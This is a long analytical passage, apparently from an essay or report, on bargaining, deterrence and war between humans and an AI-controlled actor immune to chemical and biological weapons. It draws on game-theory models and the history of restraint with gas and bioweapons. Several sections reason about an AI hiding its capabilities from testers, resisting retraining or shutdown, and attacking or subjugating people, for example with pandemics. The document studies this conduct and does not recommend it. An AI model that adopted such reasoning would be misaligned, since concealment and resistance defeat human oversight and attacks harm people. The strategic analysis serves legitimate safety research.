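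A similar cancellation could affect people facing an immune actor. Tan's nuclear formula treats waiting as safe. If people instead expect to suffer the loss D with probability r even when they do nothing, their threshold becomes (I + (1 − π − r)D)/π. It drops from 350 to 100 if r is 0.3, and to 17 if r is 0.4. Immunity thus lowers the actor's threshold directly, and may lower the human threshold by making people doubt that waiting is safe.

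The cancellation depends on believing that the danger will come whatever one does. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result in 2025 by modelling developers who had not yet begun to race. In their model, mutual restraint was stable if the harm from an AI disaster was greater than the advantage of being first. People who could still keep r low would likewise have good reason to wait.

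### Attacking before the balance shifts

Humans may attack an actor that poses little danger today if they expect it to grow stronger. Suppose a dispute lasts for two periods, with a prize worth 1 in each. The actor's chance of winning a war is p1 in the first period and p2 in the second. A war in the first period decides who gets both prizes, and each side suffers its losses from war only once. Humans make the offers, and the actor accepts any offer at least as good for it as fighting.

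In the second period, the actor could get p2 − c_A by fighting. Humans therefore offer it that much and keep 1 − p2 + c_A. In the first period, the most they can keep is the whole prize, so peace is worth at most 2 − p2 + c_A to them. If they attack immediately, they win both prizes with probability 1 − p1, which is worth 2(1 − p1) − c_H. Attacking is the better choice when

p2 − 2p1 > c_A + c_H

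Suppose p1 is 0.2 and p2 is 0.7, which makes the left side 0.3. If each side loses 0.2 by fighting, peace is worth 1.5 to humans and an early war is worth 1.4, so they wait. If the actor loses nothing by fighting, it will demand 0.7 in the second period instead of 0.5. Peace is then worth only 1.3 to humans, less than an early war, so they attack.

The actor's invulnerability harms it here. It gets 0.4 on average from the early war but could have had 0.7 by waiting. It would gladly promise to take only 0.5 in the second period, which would be enough to keep humans from attacking, but humans know that it could get 0.7 by breaking the promise once it was strong.

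These results depend on how long the second period lasts. If it is twice as long, with a prize worth 2, peace is worth at most 1.8 to humans and an early war is worth 2.2, even when war costs each side 0.2. A large enough stake in the future can therefore make a preventive attack worthwhile whether or not the actor is immune. Immunity matters most when the expected shift in power is worth about as much as the war would cost.

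An actor that expected a preventive attack could try to deter it by making war more harmful to humans. In the original example with c_A at zero, a mass-casualty weapon that raised c_H from 0.2 to 0.4 would reduce the value of an early war to 1.2, so humans would wait. This gives the actor a reason to acquire such a weapon while still weak, and gives humans a reason to attack before it does.

How fast the actor gains strength also matters. If its chance of winning rose only from 0.2 to 0.4, p2 − 2p1 would be zero and humans would not attack. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon argues that rational states can usually bargain their way through gradual shifts in power. Goldstein also notes that sudden shifts have often raised the risk of war. Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway in 1904 is one example. A rapid shift also gives the declining side less time to find allies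 or build up its own strength.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts in power towards AI systems. Their performance improves predictably as developers use more data and computing power. They sometimes acquire an ability suddenly, after earlier versions could hardly perform the task. And AI systems that help to improve AI could speed up their own progress. The evidence for the first two reasons comes largely from test scores, which are a poor guide to military strength. A jump in scores might therefore leave the military balance almost unchanged, but it could still alarm people who had no better measure, and an AI system that foresaw their reaction might attack first.

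Some disputes are especially hard to settle because the thing in dispute is a source of power, so a compromise changes the balance of power that produced it. Goldstein compares them to the fight over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have a decisive advantage. If people and an AI system disagree about whether it may improve itself, even a limited permission to do so makes it somewhat stronger. If the system agrees to have an off-switch, it loses some of its ability to resist later demands.

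### Halting instead of attacking

People may be able to stop an AI system from becoming more powerful without going to war. In the two-period example with c_A at zero, if they could keep the system's chance of winning at 0.2, they would get 0.8 in each period, or 1.6 in total. That is more than they would get from either the early war or the peace in which the system grows stronger.

In Mohseni's model, people can halt the transition to more capable and independent AI after the first period and keep their current terms. They do so when they expect a later agreement to leave them worse off. Halting makes sense for them, but it can waste a great deal. Suppose people now get 0.8 of a prize worth 1, and more capable AI would increase the prize to 2.5 but reduce their share to 30%. They would then get 0.75, so they halt. If the AI could bind itself to leave them 40%, they would get 1, and the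 AI would get 1.5 instead of the 0.2 it gets when they halt.

In Mohseni's model, a binding promise prevents all such wasteful halts, and a halt is also unnecessary if the AI system is aligned enough, meaning that it cares enough about people. But the promise would have to restrain a system that might later outwit whoever enforced it. The two sides would also have to bargain over its terms, so Mohseni recommends making the arrangement while people still have leverage. All of this assumes that people can halt the transition. If the AI system would resist, as Goldstein expects of systems with goals that conflict with people's, an attempted halt could start the war it was meant to prevent.

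People also have to know when to halt an AI. Mohseni shows that a rule of halting any highly capable AI gives every such system a reason to hide its abilities. Let V here be the value to the AI of being allowed to continue, and η the chance that testers notice the concealment. Concealment benefits the AI if the burden of concealing is less than (1 − η)V. If continuing is worth 10 and the burden is 2, testers would have to catch the AI more than 80% of the time to make honesty the better choice.

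If highly capable AI systems benefit from hiding their capability and are not too common, they all hide it in every equilibrium where each type of AI follows one fixed strategy. Evaluators then learn nothing about capability from test results. Concealment is not evidence of bad intentions either, since a system that cared about people would also hide its capability if it valued continuing to operate. Researchers have gotten language models to underperform deliberately on capability tests, but this does not establish that a model would do so for its own strategic reasons.

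Concealment makes preventive attack harder to avoid. In the two-period model, humans know p2 and can calculate whether to wait. If weak test scores could come from either a weak system or a strong one hiding its abilities, humans have to guess. They might attack a system that would never have threatened them, or miss their last chance to attack successfully. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

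### Whether attack is always the best move

In the arguments so far, war depends on the odds, the costs and the timing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) conclude more generally that under current law, people and AI systems with conflicting goals are probably in a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the human payoff.

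| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein explain their numbers with a scenario in which a company owns an AI system whose goals only partly match the company's. The company would prefer to reprogram or replace the system, and the law would support the company. The system has reason to resist, because it could not achieve its goals after being shut down. Since it would expect the government to side with the company, it would also have reason to disable many people beyond the company's managers. Salib and Goldstein count anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals as an attack, so humans could attack by retraining a model or by bombing a data centre.

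With these payoffs, attacking is the dominant strategy for both sides. By attacking, each side gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other ignores it, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein say that the exact numbers do not matter as long as their order stays the same. But that order reflects an assumption that it is much better to attack than to be attacked, and they acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game.

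The payoff of 5,000 for a surprise attack is the easiest figure to question, because an attack can fail. Suppose a surprise attack succeeds half the time and otherwise brings retaliation that leaves the attacker at −5,000. Attacking is then worth 0 on average, well below the 3,000 from peace. If this holds for both sides and the other payoffs stay the same, neither has a reason to break the peace, though each would still attack if it expected the other to. This is an assurance game, in which peace and war are both equilibria and the outcome depends on whether each side trusts the other not to attack.

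Now suppose retaliation barely hurts the AI, so a failed attack leaves it with 2,000. Its average payoff from attacking is 3,500, and attacking is again its dominant strategy. Humans would still prefer peace, but they know the AI will attack, so their best response is to attack too. The peaceful equilibrium therefore disappears even if only one side is safe from retaliation.

An AI's dependence on people could restore deterrence. If the AI needed human workers and a successful attack would leave it with a payoff of only 2,500, it would do better to leave people alone as long as they did the same. The human payoff from attacking is also uncertain. A company that shuts down a flawed system gains a lot if it can replace that system with a better one, but much less if every replacement is likely to have the same flaws.

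The outcome also depends on whether fighting back would be worse for humans than submitting. If their payoff were −1,000 for fighting back and 0 for submitting, they would submit, and the AI could take control without much of a war. A large enough mass-casualty weapon might create such payoffs.

The game also leaves out bargaining, so neither side can offer the other a larger share. Salib and Goldstein propose legal rights that would let AI systems trade with people, which would make peace worth more than the 3,000 in the table. If an AI expected 3,500 from attacking, people could give it 600 of their own 3,000. It would then have 3,600 at peace and would no longer gain by attacking. People would keep 2,400, more than they could expect from a war, but they would have to trust the AI not to use the payment to improve its chances and then attack.

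## Shared limits on war and the record of chemical and biological weapons

Countries that fail to keep the peace can still limit how they fight. Britain and Germany fought each other for more than five years in the Second World War, and although both had poison gas, neither used it on the battlefield. If they held back only because each feared being gassed in return, their example offers little reassurance about an AI-controlled actor that gas cannot hurt. But if they had other reasons too, some of those might also restrain such an actor.

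### Limits that both sides can recognise

Enemies at war can rarely negotiate detailed rules. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that they can still settle on a focal point, a limit so conspicuous that each side expects the other to notice it. "No gas" is a good focal point because it is simple. If some gas were allowed, both sides would have to guess how much, where and against whom, and if their guesses differed they might end up with no limit at all. In the Korean War, both sides could recognise a river or a coastline as a boundary, and using no atomic weapons was a much easier limit to keep than a cap on the size of atomic bombs would have been.

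A limit also needs enforcement. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling described any understanding about gas as "enforceable only by threat of reciprocal use". The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had outlawed gas in war, but he thought it only gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they chose. He saw the same reciprocity in the treatment of prisoners, since an army has a reason to keep its captives healthy when the enemy holds captives too.

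Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. The payoffs are symmetric, so the table shows only one side's.

| | Other side fights a total war | Other side fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight a total war** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Fight a limited war** | 0 | 0.4 |

If q is the chance that the other side will keep to the limits, keeping to them is worth 0.4q and breaking them is worth 0.1 + 0.2q. Each side therefore holds back only if it thinks q is above 0.5. Focal points help by giving both sides a reason to think q is that high.

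Goldstein argues that many of these focal points would be missing in a war between AI systems and people. If any AI system might take part in the fighting, there may be no AI civilians for people to spare in return for their own. Armies sometimes leave farms and homes standing so that the enemy will do the same, but AI systems may have no comparable territory. Their data centres may be inside human cities, where people could not attack them without killing other people. AI systems also might not see chemical and biological weapons as a special category. Reciprocity requires a response "analogous to what was done to us", which may not exist in such a war.

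This argument combines two problems, finding a limit and wanting to keep it. Schelling's account suggests that the first is easier to solve than Goldstein thinks. He wrote that enemies may have to accept a limit that favours one of them, because it is the only one they can both recognise. The two sides in the Korean War kept different limits. The United States did not bomb China, and its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan. Schelling also thought that one side could create a focal point by announcing it. If a parachutist mentions, before an accident separates him from his companion, that he would head for the highest hill, the companion will probably go there to meet him, even if the companion hates climbing. An AI system that had learned from human writing would know that people regard biological weapons as a special category, so "no biological weapons" could be an obvious limit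 even though only people would need its protection.

The second problem is harder. Suppose total war does not hurt the actor and is worth 0.3 to it whatever people do. It will keep to the limits only if it thinks q is above 0.75. If it valued attacking people who were holding back at 0.5, it would break the limits even if it was certain people would keep them, so a clearer focal point would not help. People would need a response that made the actor worse off, though not necessarily through the same kind of harm, and Goldstein suggests deliberately creating such equivalents.

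### Gas in the Second World War

Between the world wars, governments condemned three ways of fighting as inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of non-military targets, and poison gas. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) examined why Britain and Germany kept only the limit on gas, although both had wanted limits on all three. Each had cities within range of the other's bombers, so shared vulnerability alone cannot explain the difference.

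Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an organisation's beliefs about the best way to fight. When an accident involves a weapon the military likes, it treats the accident as a provocation, but when it dislikes the weapon, it looks for an excuse to ignore what happened. Britain's air force believed in strategic bombing, and Britain bombed Berlin after German aircraft bombed London by accident in 1940. Accidents with gas had no such effect. Polish defenders of a bridge killed several German soldiers with gas in 1939, and the German military correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The disaster killed about 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, and the Allies tried to cover it up.

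Neither the British nor the German army wanted to use gas. British officers disliked chemists interfering in their work and looked down on technical weapons. German doctrine relied on fast movement, which gas impeded. Gas also clogged supply lines and produced casualties who needed intensive care.

Fear of retaliation mattered as well. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that the Allies would use gas against Germany if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* (Legro, 2000) says that fear of Allied retaliation significantly influenced at least the German armed forces, alongside shortages of raw material and early success with conventional weapons. British behaviour towards Japan helps to separate the effect of fear from that of culture. In 1942 the British army chose to ignore strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China, because retaliating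 might bring gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, so fear cannot explain why the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence.

The third explanation is moral taboo. Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that governments feared retaliation with gas more than with firebombs, which were also horrific, because decades of law and public revulsion had set gas apart. Much of this history was accidental. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, which no one had yet developed, largely because delegates thought the ban was unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and supporters of gas warfare exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and funding, but the fear they created strengthened the campaign for a ban. Legal and moral opposition then helped keep gas from becoming a standard weapon, so armies were poorly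 prepared to use it when war came.

Price and Tannenwald's best evidence is that the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective. They say Japan could not have retaliated, although Britain's worries about India suggest that this was less clear earlier in the war. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of enlisted American soldiers in Hawaii. Up to 91% supported using chemical weapons against Japan, including 67% who supported only retaliation and 24% who were willing to use them first. Most of these soldiers seem to have accepted a rule that depended on what the enemy did, which is closer to Schelling's reciprocity than to an absolute taboo.

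A simpler explanation is that gas was not very useful. acoup.blog's *Collections* (2020) argues that modern armies gave up chemical weapons for this reason, just as they gave up bombing from zeppelins. Price and Tannenwald, however, argue that military experts never agreed on this and often judged gas useful.

Shared vulnerability also contributed to the military's dislike of gas. An army that uses gas has to protect its own soldiers from it, and protective equipment slows them down. As the Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* observes, chemical and biological warfare is the only kind that exclusively targets living things. An army of machines could advance through gas without masks, which would remove some of the practical objections to using it as well as the fear of retaliation. Gas would still be useless against other machines.

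### Victims who could not reply in kind

If fear of retaliation in kind was an important restraint, attackers should have used gas more readily against victims who could not retaliate in kind, and some did. Italy used gas after invading Ethiopia in October 1935, even though it had ratified the Geneva Protocol. *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009) examines that war. Iraq used gas repeatedly in the 1980s against Iran, which had little ability to respond in kind, and against Iraqi Kurds, who had none.

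Both governments made excuses. Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of the war and called it self-defence. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, said in 1988 that views on the matter differed and added, "You are living on a civilized continent." Price and Tannenwald point out that neither government defended gas as humane, as Germany had in the First World War, and take this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger. But it still did not protect people to whom the attacker thought it did not apply, and an AI system that did not identify with any human society might think it applied to no one.

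But many victims of war who could not retaliate in kind were never attacked with deadly gas. Price and Tannenwald's examples include the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam, where the United States used tear gas and herbicides but not deadlier chemicals. The United States also did not use nuclear weapons again in the decade after 1945, though it had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. Price and Tannenwald attribute this partly to moral concerns, but also to public and allied opinion, a shortage of bombs and chance. Being unable to retaliate in kind therefore raised the risk of attack but did not make it certain.

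A state can also threaten to retaliate against a chemical attack with other weapons. Iraq still had chemical weapons in 1991 but did not use them against the American-led coalition, which had nuclear weapons and had warned of severe consequences. The warning may have deterred Iraq, but the coalition soldiers' protective equipment and quick advance may also explain why Iraq did not use them.

Sometimes the threat comes from a third party. In August 2013 a gas attack in Syria killed many people. According to *The World's Red Line* (Price, 2013), the attack moved other countries to act when more than 100,000 earlier casualties in the war had not. Under threat of American air strikes, the Syrian government agreed to give up its declared chemical weapons. An outside power could protect people from an AI-controlled actor in the same way if it could damage something the actor needed. But in a war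 between AI systems and all of humanity, the only outsiders would be other AI systems.

### Biological weapons and harm to one's own side

Governments have used biological weapons much less than gas. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, count only about two dozen countries with organised biological weapons programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and no more than ten at any one time. Most programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China during the Second World War, and China could not respond in kind.

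Cross and Carus think that low military value explains this better than moral taboo does. They argue that states willingly sign treaties against weapons that seem almost useless, especially if signing improves their standing. They add that norms against biological weapons have recently come under more pressure, but the number of programmes has not risen. They accept that norms matter, since nearly every government with a programme has hidden it. The Soviet Union's experience suggests that law alone is a weak restraint. Its programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued after the treaty banning biological weapons took effect in 1975.

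President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969. According to Biberman's *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, Nixon cited their "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and considered them of little use on the battlefield and unreliable as a deterrent. He also hoped that giving them up would reduce criticism of the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

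The philosophers Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue from shared vulnerability in the essay collection *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024). They say a highly contagious and lethal pathogen is too dangerous for a state to use, because it would probably spread to the state's own citizens and leaders. Other states know this, so they have no reason to believe a threat to use it and no reason to build a matching stockpile. Even if the state had a vaccine that protected 97% of its population, the other 3% could die.

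Curran and Eyal recognise that this reasoning would weaken if protection improved, because leaders would have less reason to hold back if they were surer that their own people would survive. An immune actor that neither needs people nor cares about them is like a state with a perfect vaccine for everyone it wants to protect, so people would have good reason to believe its threats. But people would still gain nothing from building their own biological stockpile, since it could not harm the actor. At least this part of the argument against an arms race still holds.

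Shared vulnerability also partly explains why biological weapons have doubtful military value. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, explains that an attacker cannot aim or time a virus, and that a vaccination programme to protect the attacker's own people would be hard to hide. Most people who want to cause harm would therefore do better with a bomb, a gun or a cyberattack. An immune actor would have the same trouble with timing, and a pandemic would be a poor way to seize a particular power station by a set date. But poor aim is a drawback only to an attacker that wants to spare someone, and an actor with no population to protect would not need a vaccination programme that could expose its plans.

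An actor that depended on human workers would still have much the same reason as a government to avoid a contagious weapon.

### Aum Shinrikyo

A few people have wanted to kill on a very large scale despite being physically vulnerable themselves. The best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war and taught that killing could benefit the victim spiritually. The group had money, laboratories and scientifically trained members. It began trying to make biological weapons in 1990, but none of its attempts is known to have killed anyone. Its gas attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, were more effective. The subway attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

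Neither the taboo nor the law prevented these attacks, and the threat of punishment may have hastened the second. Aum's leaders expected a police raid and hoped a subway attack would disrupt it. Police raided the group's buildings two days later anyway and arrested many of its members over the following months.

The group killed far fewer people than it had hoped to, mainly because it lacked the ability. In Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane argue more generally that, because some non-state groups have apocalyptic aims that ordinary incentives do not affect, the most effective strategy is to limit what such groups can do.

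Aum also depended on people who could make mistakes, fall ill or talk to the police. Its own gas injured some of its members. An AI system that needed human accomplices would have similar problems, but one that controlled robots might not. Police could not stop such a system by arresting a single leader if copies were running elsewhere. One group is too little evidence to show how often a lack of ability would stop such an actor. But it does show that people can lose the usual moral restraints while still being physically vulnerable, so human vulnerability has never been a complete safeguard.

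### The neutron bomb

People have already argued about the neutron bomb, a nuclear warhead that seemed to kill people and spare their equipment. In June 1977 the *Washington Post* reported that the United States planned to build the warhead, which released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. It was meant to stop a Soviet invasion of West Germany by killing tank crews while doing less damage to nearby towns.

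The idea caused outrage. Soviet propaganda called it the perfect capitalist weapon because it would spare property rather than people, and Egon Bahr, a leading West German Social Democrat, called it a perversion of thought. These critics exaggerated how much property it would spare, since the blast would still have destroyed nearby buildings. President Carter postponed production in April 1978, after European allies had been reluctant to commit publicly to accepting the weapon. President Reagan approved production in 1981, but the United States never deployed the warheads in Europe.

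Supporters of the neutron bomb thought that a threat to use it would be more believable because it would do less damage to the country it was defending. Opponents feared that leaders would find it easier to use for the same reason, and that once they had used a small nuclear weapon, they might go on to use larger ones. Both effects would be stronger for an AI-controlled actor with a weapon that could not hurt it.

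Such an actor might also prefer a weapon that spared equipment, because it could use the power stations and factories afterwards. NATO had no such aim in West Germany, where it wanted to protect the population as well as the buildings. The Soviet Union could also have retaliated against the people of NATO countries, and Carter needed the support of allied governments that answered to voters. An AI system running a democratic state's forces might face the same political constraints, but one acting on its own would not.

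### Which restraints would still apply

The table lists the main restraints in these cases and whether each would still bind an immune actor.

| Restraint | Where it seems to have mattered | Would it bind an immune actor? |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation in kind | Britain and Germany, with gas | No |
| Retaliation by other means | Syria in 2013, and possibly Iraq in 1991 | Yes, if someone can damage what it values |
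| Harm to one's own side | Renunciation of biological weapons | Only if it needs people or cares about them |
| Doubtful military value | Most biological programmes, and gas in the Second World War | Partly, because effects would still be slow or unpredictable |
| Moral taboo and law | American restraint against Japan, but not Italy or Iraq | Only if it shares the taboo or needs the support of people who do |
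| Lack of ability | Aum Shinrikyo | Yes, until it gains the ability |

Several restraints often applied at once, so we cannot tell from the historical record how much each contributed. Shared vulnerability clearly accounts for more than the first row, because it also made chemical and biological weapons awkward to use and gave governments a reason to accept laws against them. But it was not the only restraint, since some armies held back even when the other side could not retaliate.

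Past restraint would also limit an AI system that took over a state's forces. Most states have no biological weapons ready for use, and many have destroyed their chemical stockpiles. Even a system that did not share the taboo would first have to build or obtain any weapons that earlier governments had decided not to keep.

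## What can still deter or stop such an actor

An AI-controlled actor is immune to some weapons, but people can still damage the machines it runs on, give it something worth keeping or make its attack less likely to work. Each of these changes a term in the inequality sG < k + qL. In the running example, an attack takes 10 units to mount and has a 0.6 chance of gaining 100. The actor will hold back only if it expects to lose more than 50 further units, or if its chance of success falls far enough.

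### Threats to hardware and power

An AI system needs chips, electricity and cooling, so a threat to destroy them can make L positive even for an actor that cares about nobody. The size of L depends on how far the damage would set back the actor's goals.

Suppose the actor has ten data centres worth 20 units each and people could destroy three of them. L is then 60, which is just enough to deter an attack if the actor thinks retaliation is 90% likely. The table shows how easily that could change. As before, r is the chance that the actor would suffer the same loss even if it did not attack, so the threat contributes (q − r)L.

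| Situation | q | r | L | k + (q − r)L | Does the actor attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten large data centres | 0.9 | 0 | 60 | 64 | No |
| The same equipment at 40 sites | 0.9 | 0 | 15 | 23.5 | Yes |
| Ten large data centres inside cities | 0.3 | 0 | 60 | 28 | Yes |
| The actor expects to lose them anyway | 0.9 | 0.85 | 60 | 13 | Yes |

When the actor spreads the same equipment over 40 sites, it loses only 15 units if three are destroyed. People would have to destroy 12 to do as much damage as before. But protecting hardware takes time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that burying a data centre can take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, that a project large enough to matter could cost several hundred billion dollars, and that nothing can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. An actor that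 wanted safe hardware would therefore have to start long before it attacked. But it might not need to hide the work if the companies that owned the hardware wanted dispersed or underground sites for their own reasons.

Data centres inside cities reduce q, because a government may be unwilling to kill its own citizens to destroy them. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building large data centres in remote areas, as nuclear states did with missile silos. This would reduce the deaths from a strike, but hospitals and banks would still be harmed by losing any services the machines provided. The more an economy relies on the same machines as the actor, the harder it is to believe that a government would destroy them. Michael Vermeer of RAND, whom Salib and Goldstein cite, has argued that countering a rogue AI might require a global internet shutdown.

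Someone must also be willing and able to carry out the threat. A company might hesitate to wreck its own property, and a government that bombed data centres in another country could start a second war. During a pandemic, the people who would have to act might be ill or dead. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand", an automatic system that would destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI took over. They compare it to a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons after the country's leaders had died.

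Such a system would raise q but could also raise r, because it might malfunction. If it responded to 95% of attacks but had a 30% chance of destroying the data centres by mistake, it would add (0.95 − 0.30) × 60, or 39 units, to the right side, compared with 54 units from a human threat that was 90% likely to be carried out. The actor would also have a strong reason to disable the system before attacking, and any human survivors would lose the same resources.

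Governments could instead try to keep data centres vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an understanding among states not to fortify them, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. This would preserve one way to hurt an AI system that is immune to disease. But leaving data centres open to attack by a government trying to stop a dangerous AI would also leave them open to everyone else.

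### Sabotage threats between states

The treaty idea is part of a larger proposal, which Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to building an AI far superior to its rivals' would threaten their survival whether it kept control of the AI or lost it. The rivals would therefore sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would not attempt it. The rivals might first spy on the developers, then secretly interfere with training, then launch overt cyberattacks on cooling or power systems. Missile strikes would be one of the last steps, and Hendrycks and colleagues think they would probably be unnecessary.

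The threat is aimed at the governments and companies that own the AI systems, although the sabotage would damage the systems themselves. The owners decide whether to continue the project, and L is what they would lose if a rival wrecked it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the scheme works only if dangerous AI stays in the hands of rational actors, and that extremist groups with large numbers of chips would undermine it. An AI system that had escaped its owner's control would also be outside the arrangement, so the same sabotage might destroy it without having deterred it.

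The proposal could still help indirectly, by discouraging states from building such a system. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims, using the example of a Chinese response to an American project. First, China would have to expect the project to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70% likely. Second, China would have to be able to delay the project by at least six months through sabotage, which Delaney considers 60% likely if the first claim is true. Third, the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war, which Delaney also puts at 60%. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

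Critics have challenged each step. AI development has no obvious point at which sabotage becomes justified, so a state could gradually enlarge its project without ever giving its rivals a clear reason to act. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a member shot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than it would be if members never fired. Sabotage might also fail if developers moved training underground or spread it over many sites, and even if it succeeded, it might provoke retaliation. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists preventive war among the dangers of an AI race, especially if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others.

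Rivals must also be able to detect what they want to stop. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses using force to uphold limits on AI development. This approach assumes that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and that interrupting it will prevent AI systems from becoming smarter than people. An AI system that hid its abilities from its own developers would probably hide them from foreign spies too.

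Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* rejects the analogy with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja's *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) argues that states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that the right precautions could turn this temptation into stable deterrence. One possible precaution is to avoid the strongest computer security. Delaney points out that anyone who wants mutual sabotage to work has a reason to oppose such security, because it would stop rivals from monitoring a project. But weaker security might also make it easier for an AI system to copy itself to machines its owner does not control.

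### Rights as something to lose

The last row of the table describes an actor that expects to lose its data centres whatever it does. Salib and Goldstein think current law puts AI systems in this position, because a system that expects its owner to delete or retrain it has nothing worse to fear from a court. They cite the economist George Stigler's similar point that someone already facing execution cannot be punished more severely for a further crime.

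People could restore deterrence here by lowering r, the chance the actor thinks it has of losing its data centres even if it doesn't attack. If r were only 5%, the expected loss from retaliation would rise from 3 units to 51, which would deter the attack without any new threat.

Salib and Goldstein consider a right not to be deleted fragile on its own. In one of their examples, people can get 5,000 units by exploiting an AI system that does not fight back. If they give it 1,500, it obeys, because fighting would get it only 1,000. People keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploitation yielded only 3,999, no division would work. Giving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting would leave people with 2,999, so they would do better to leave it alone, and the original conflict would return. People also give something up whenever they honour the right, so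 an AI system might not expect them to honour it for long.

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems three rights that companies already have, which are the rights to make contracts, own property and bring tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm). For example, a system might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Property rights would prevent its owner from confiscating the computing time, and tort rights would prevent customers from getting a better price by threatening to destroy the system.

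A contract not to go to war would be worthless because the winner could abolish the courts. But courts can enforce small trades, and the gains from these add up. In the model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, as in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more from peace than it would have from the attack.

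In this total, a trade in the distant future is worth as much as one today. If each trade is worth only a fraction δ as much as the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, an AI system would attack if it valued a gain a year from now at less than about 80% of the same gain today. A patient system could also attack if it doubted that people would keep honouring its contracts. Larger trades would make peace more attractive, but Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that each side would still attack if it expected the other to.

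There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In an experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a 1999 review in which studies linking trade to peace outnumbered those finding the opposite by about two to one. All of this evidence comes from people, who would also have suffered in a war, so it cannot show whether trade alone would restrain a party that would not suffer in one.

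### What happens when trade stops paying

In the inequality, k includes the trade an AI system would lose by killing its customers, along with lost labour, and L includes property that people could seize or destroy. If future trade is worth 30 units to the system and its property is worth 40, with q at 0.9 and r at zero, the right side is 10 + 30 + 36, or 76, and the system does not attack. If it no longer needs human labour and trade is worth only 5 units, the right side falls to 51 and it attacks.

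Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain valuable for longer than many people think. Even an AI system that did everything better than people might hire them for some tasks to free its own time or equipment for more valuable work. They compare such a system to a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Doing so would cost her $500 in lost work, so she pays an accountant $300.

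This argument depends on what the AI system is short of. If it is short of chips, it can hire people to maintain its buildings and save the chips for more important work, since people do not need chips. If it is short of energy, people use up energy it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. They suggest that a more capable AI might end the shortage by developing fusion power, but it might attack before then. Trade in resources alone would not last either, because it ends once each side has what it values most.

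Salib and Goldstein also argue that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore the costs of war. It would need cheap weapons that devastated people, left resources intact, and worked too quickly for people to destroy those resources in revenge. A less powerful AI could start a pandemic, which would devastate people without damaging resources such as power stations. But a pandemic would spread slowly enough to give people some time to respond. An AI's costs of war could therefore fall sooner than Salib and Goldstein suggest, though not to zero.

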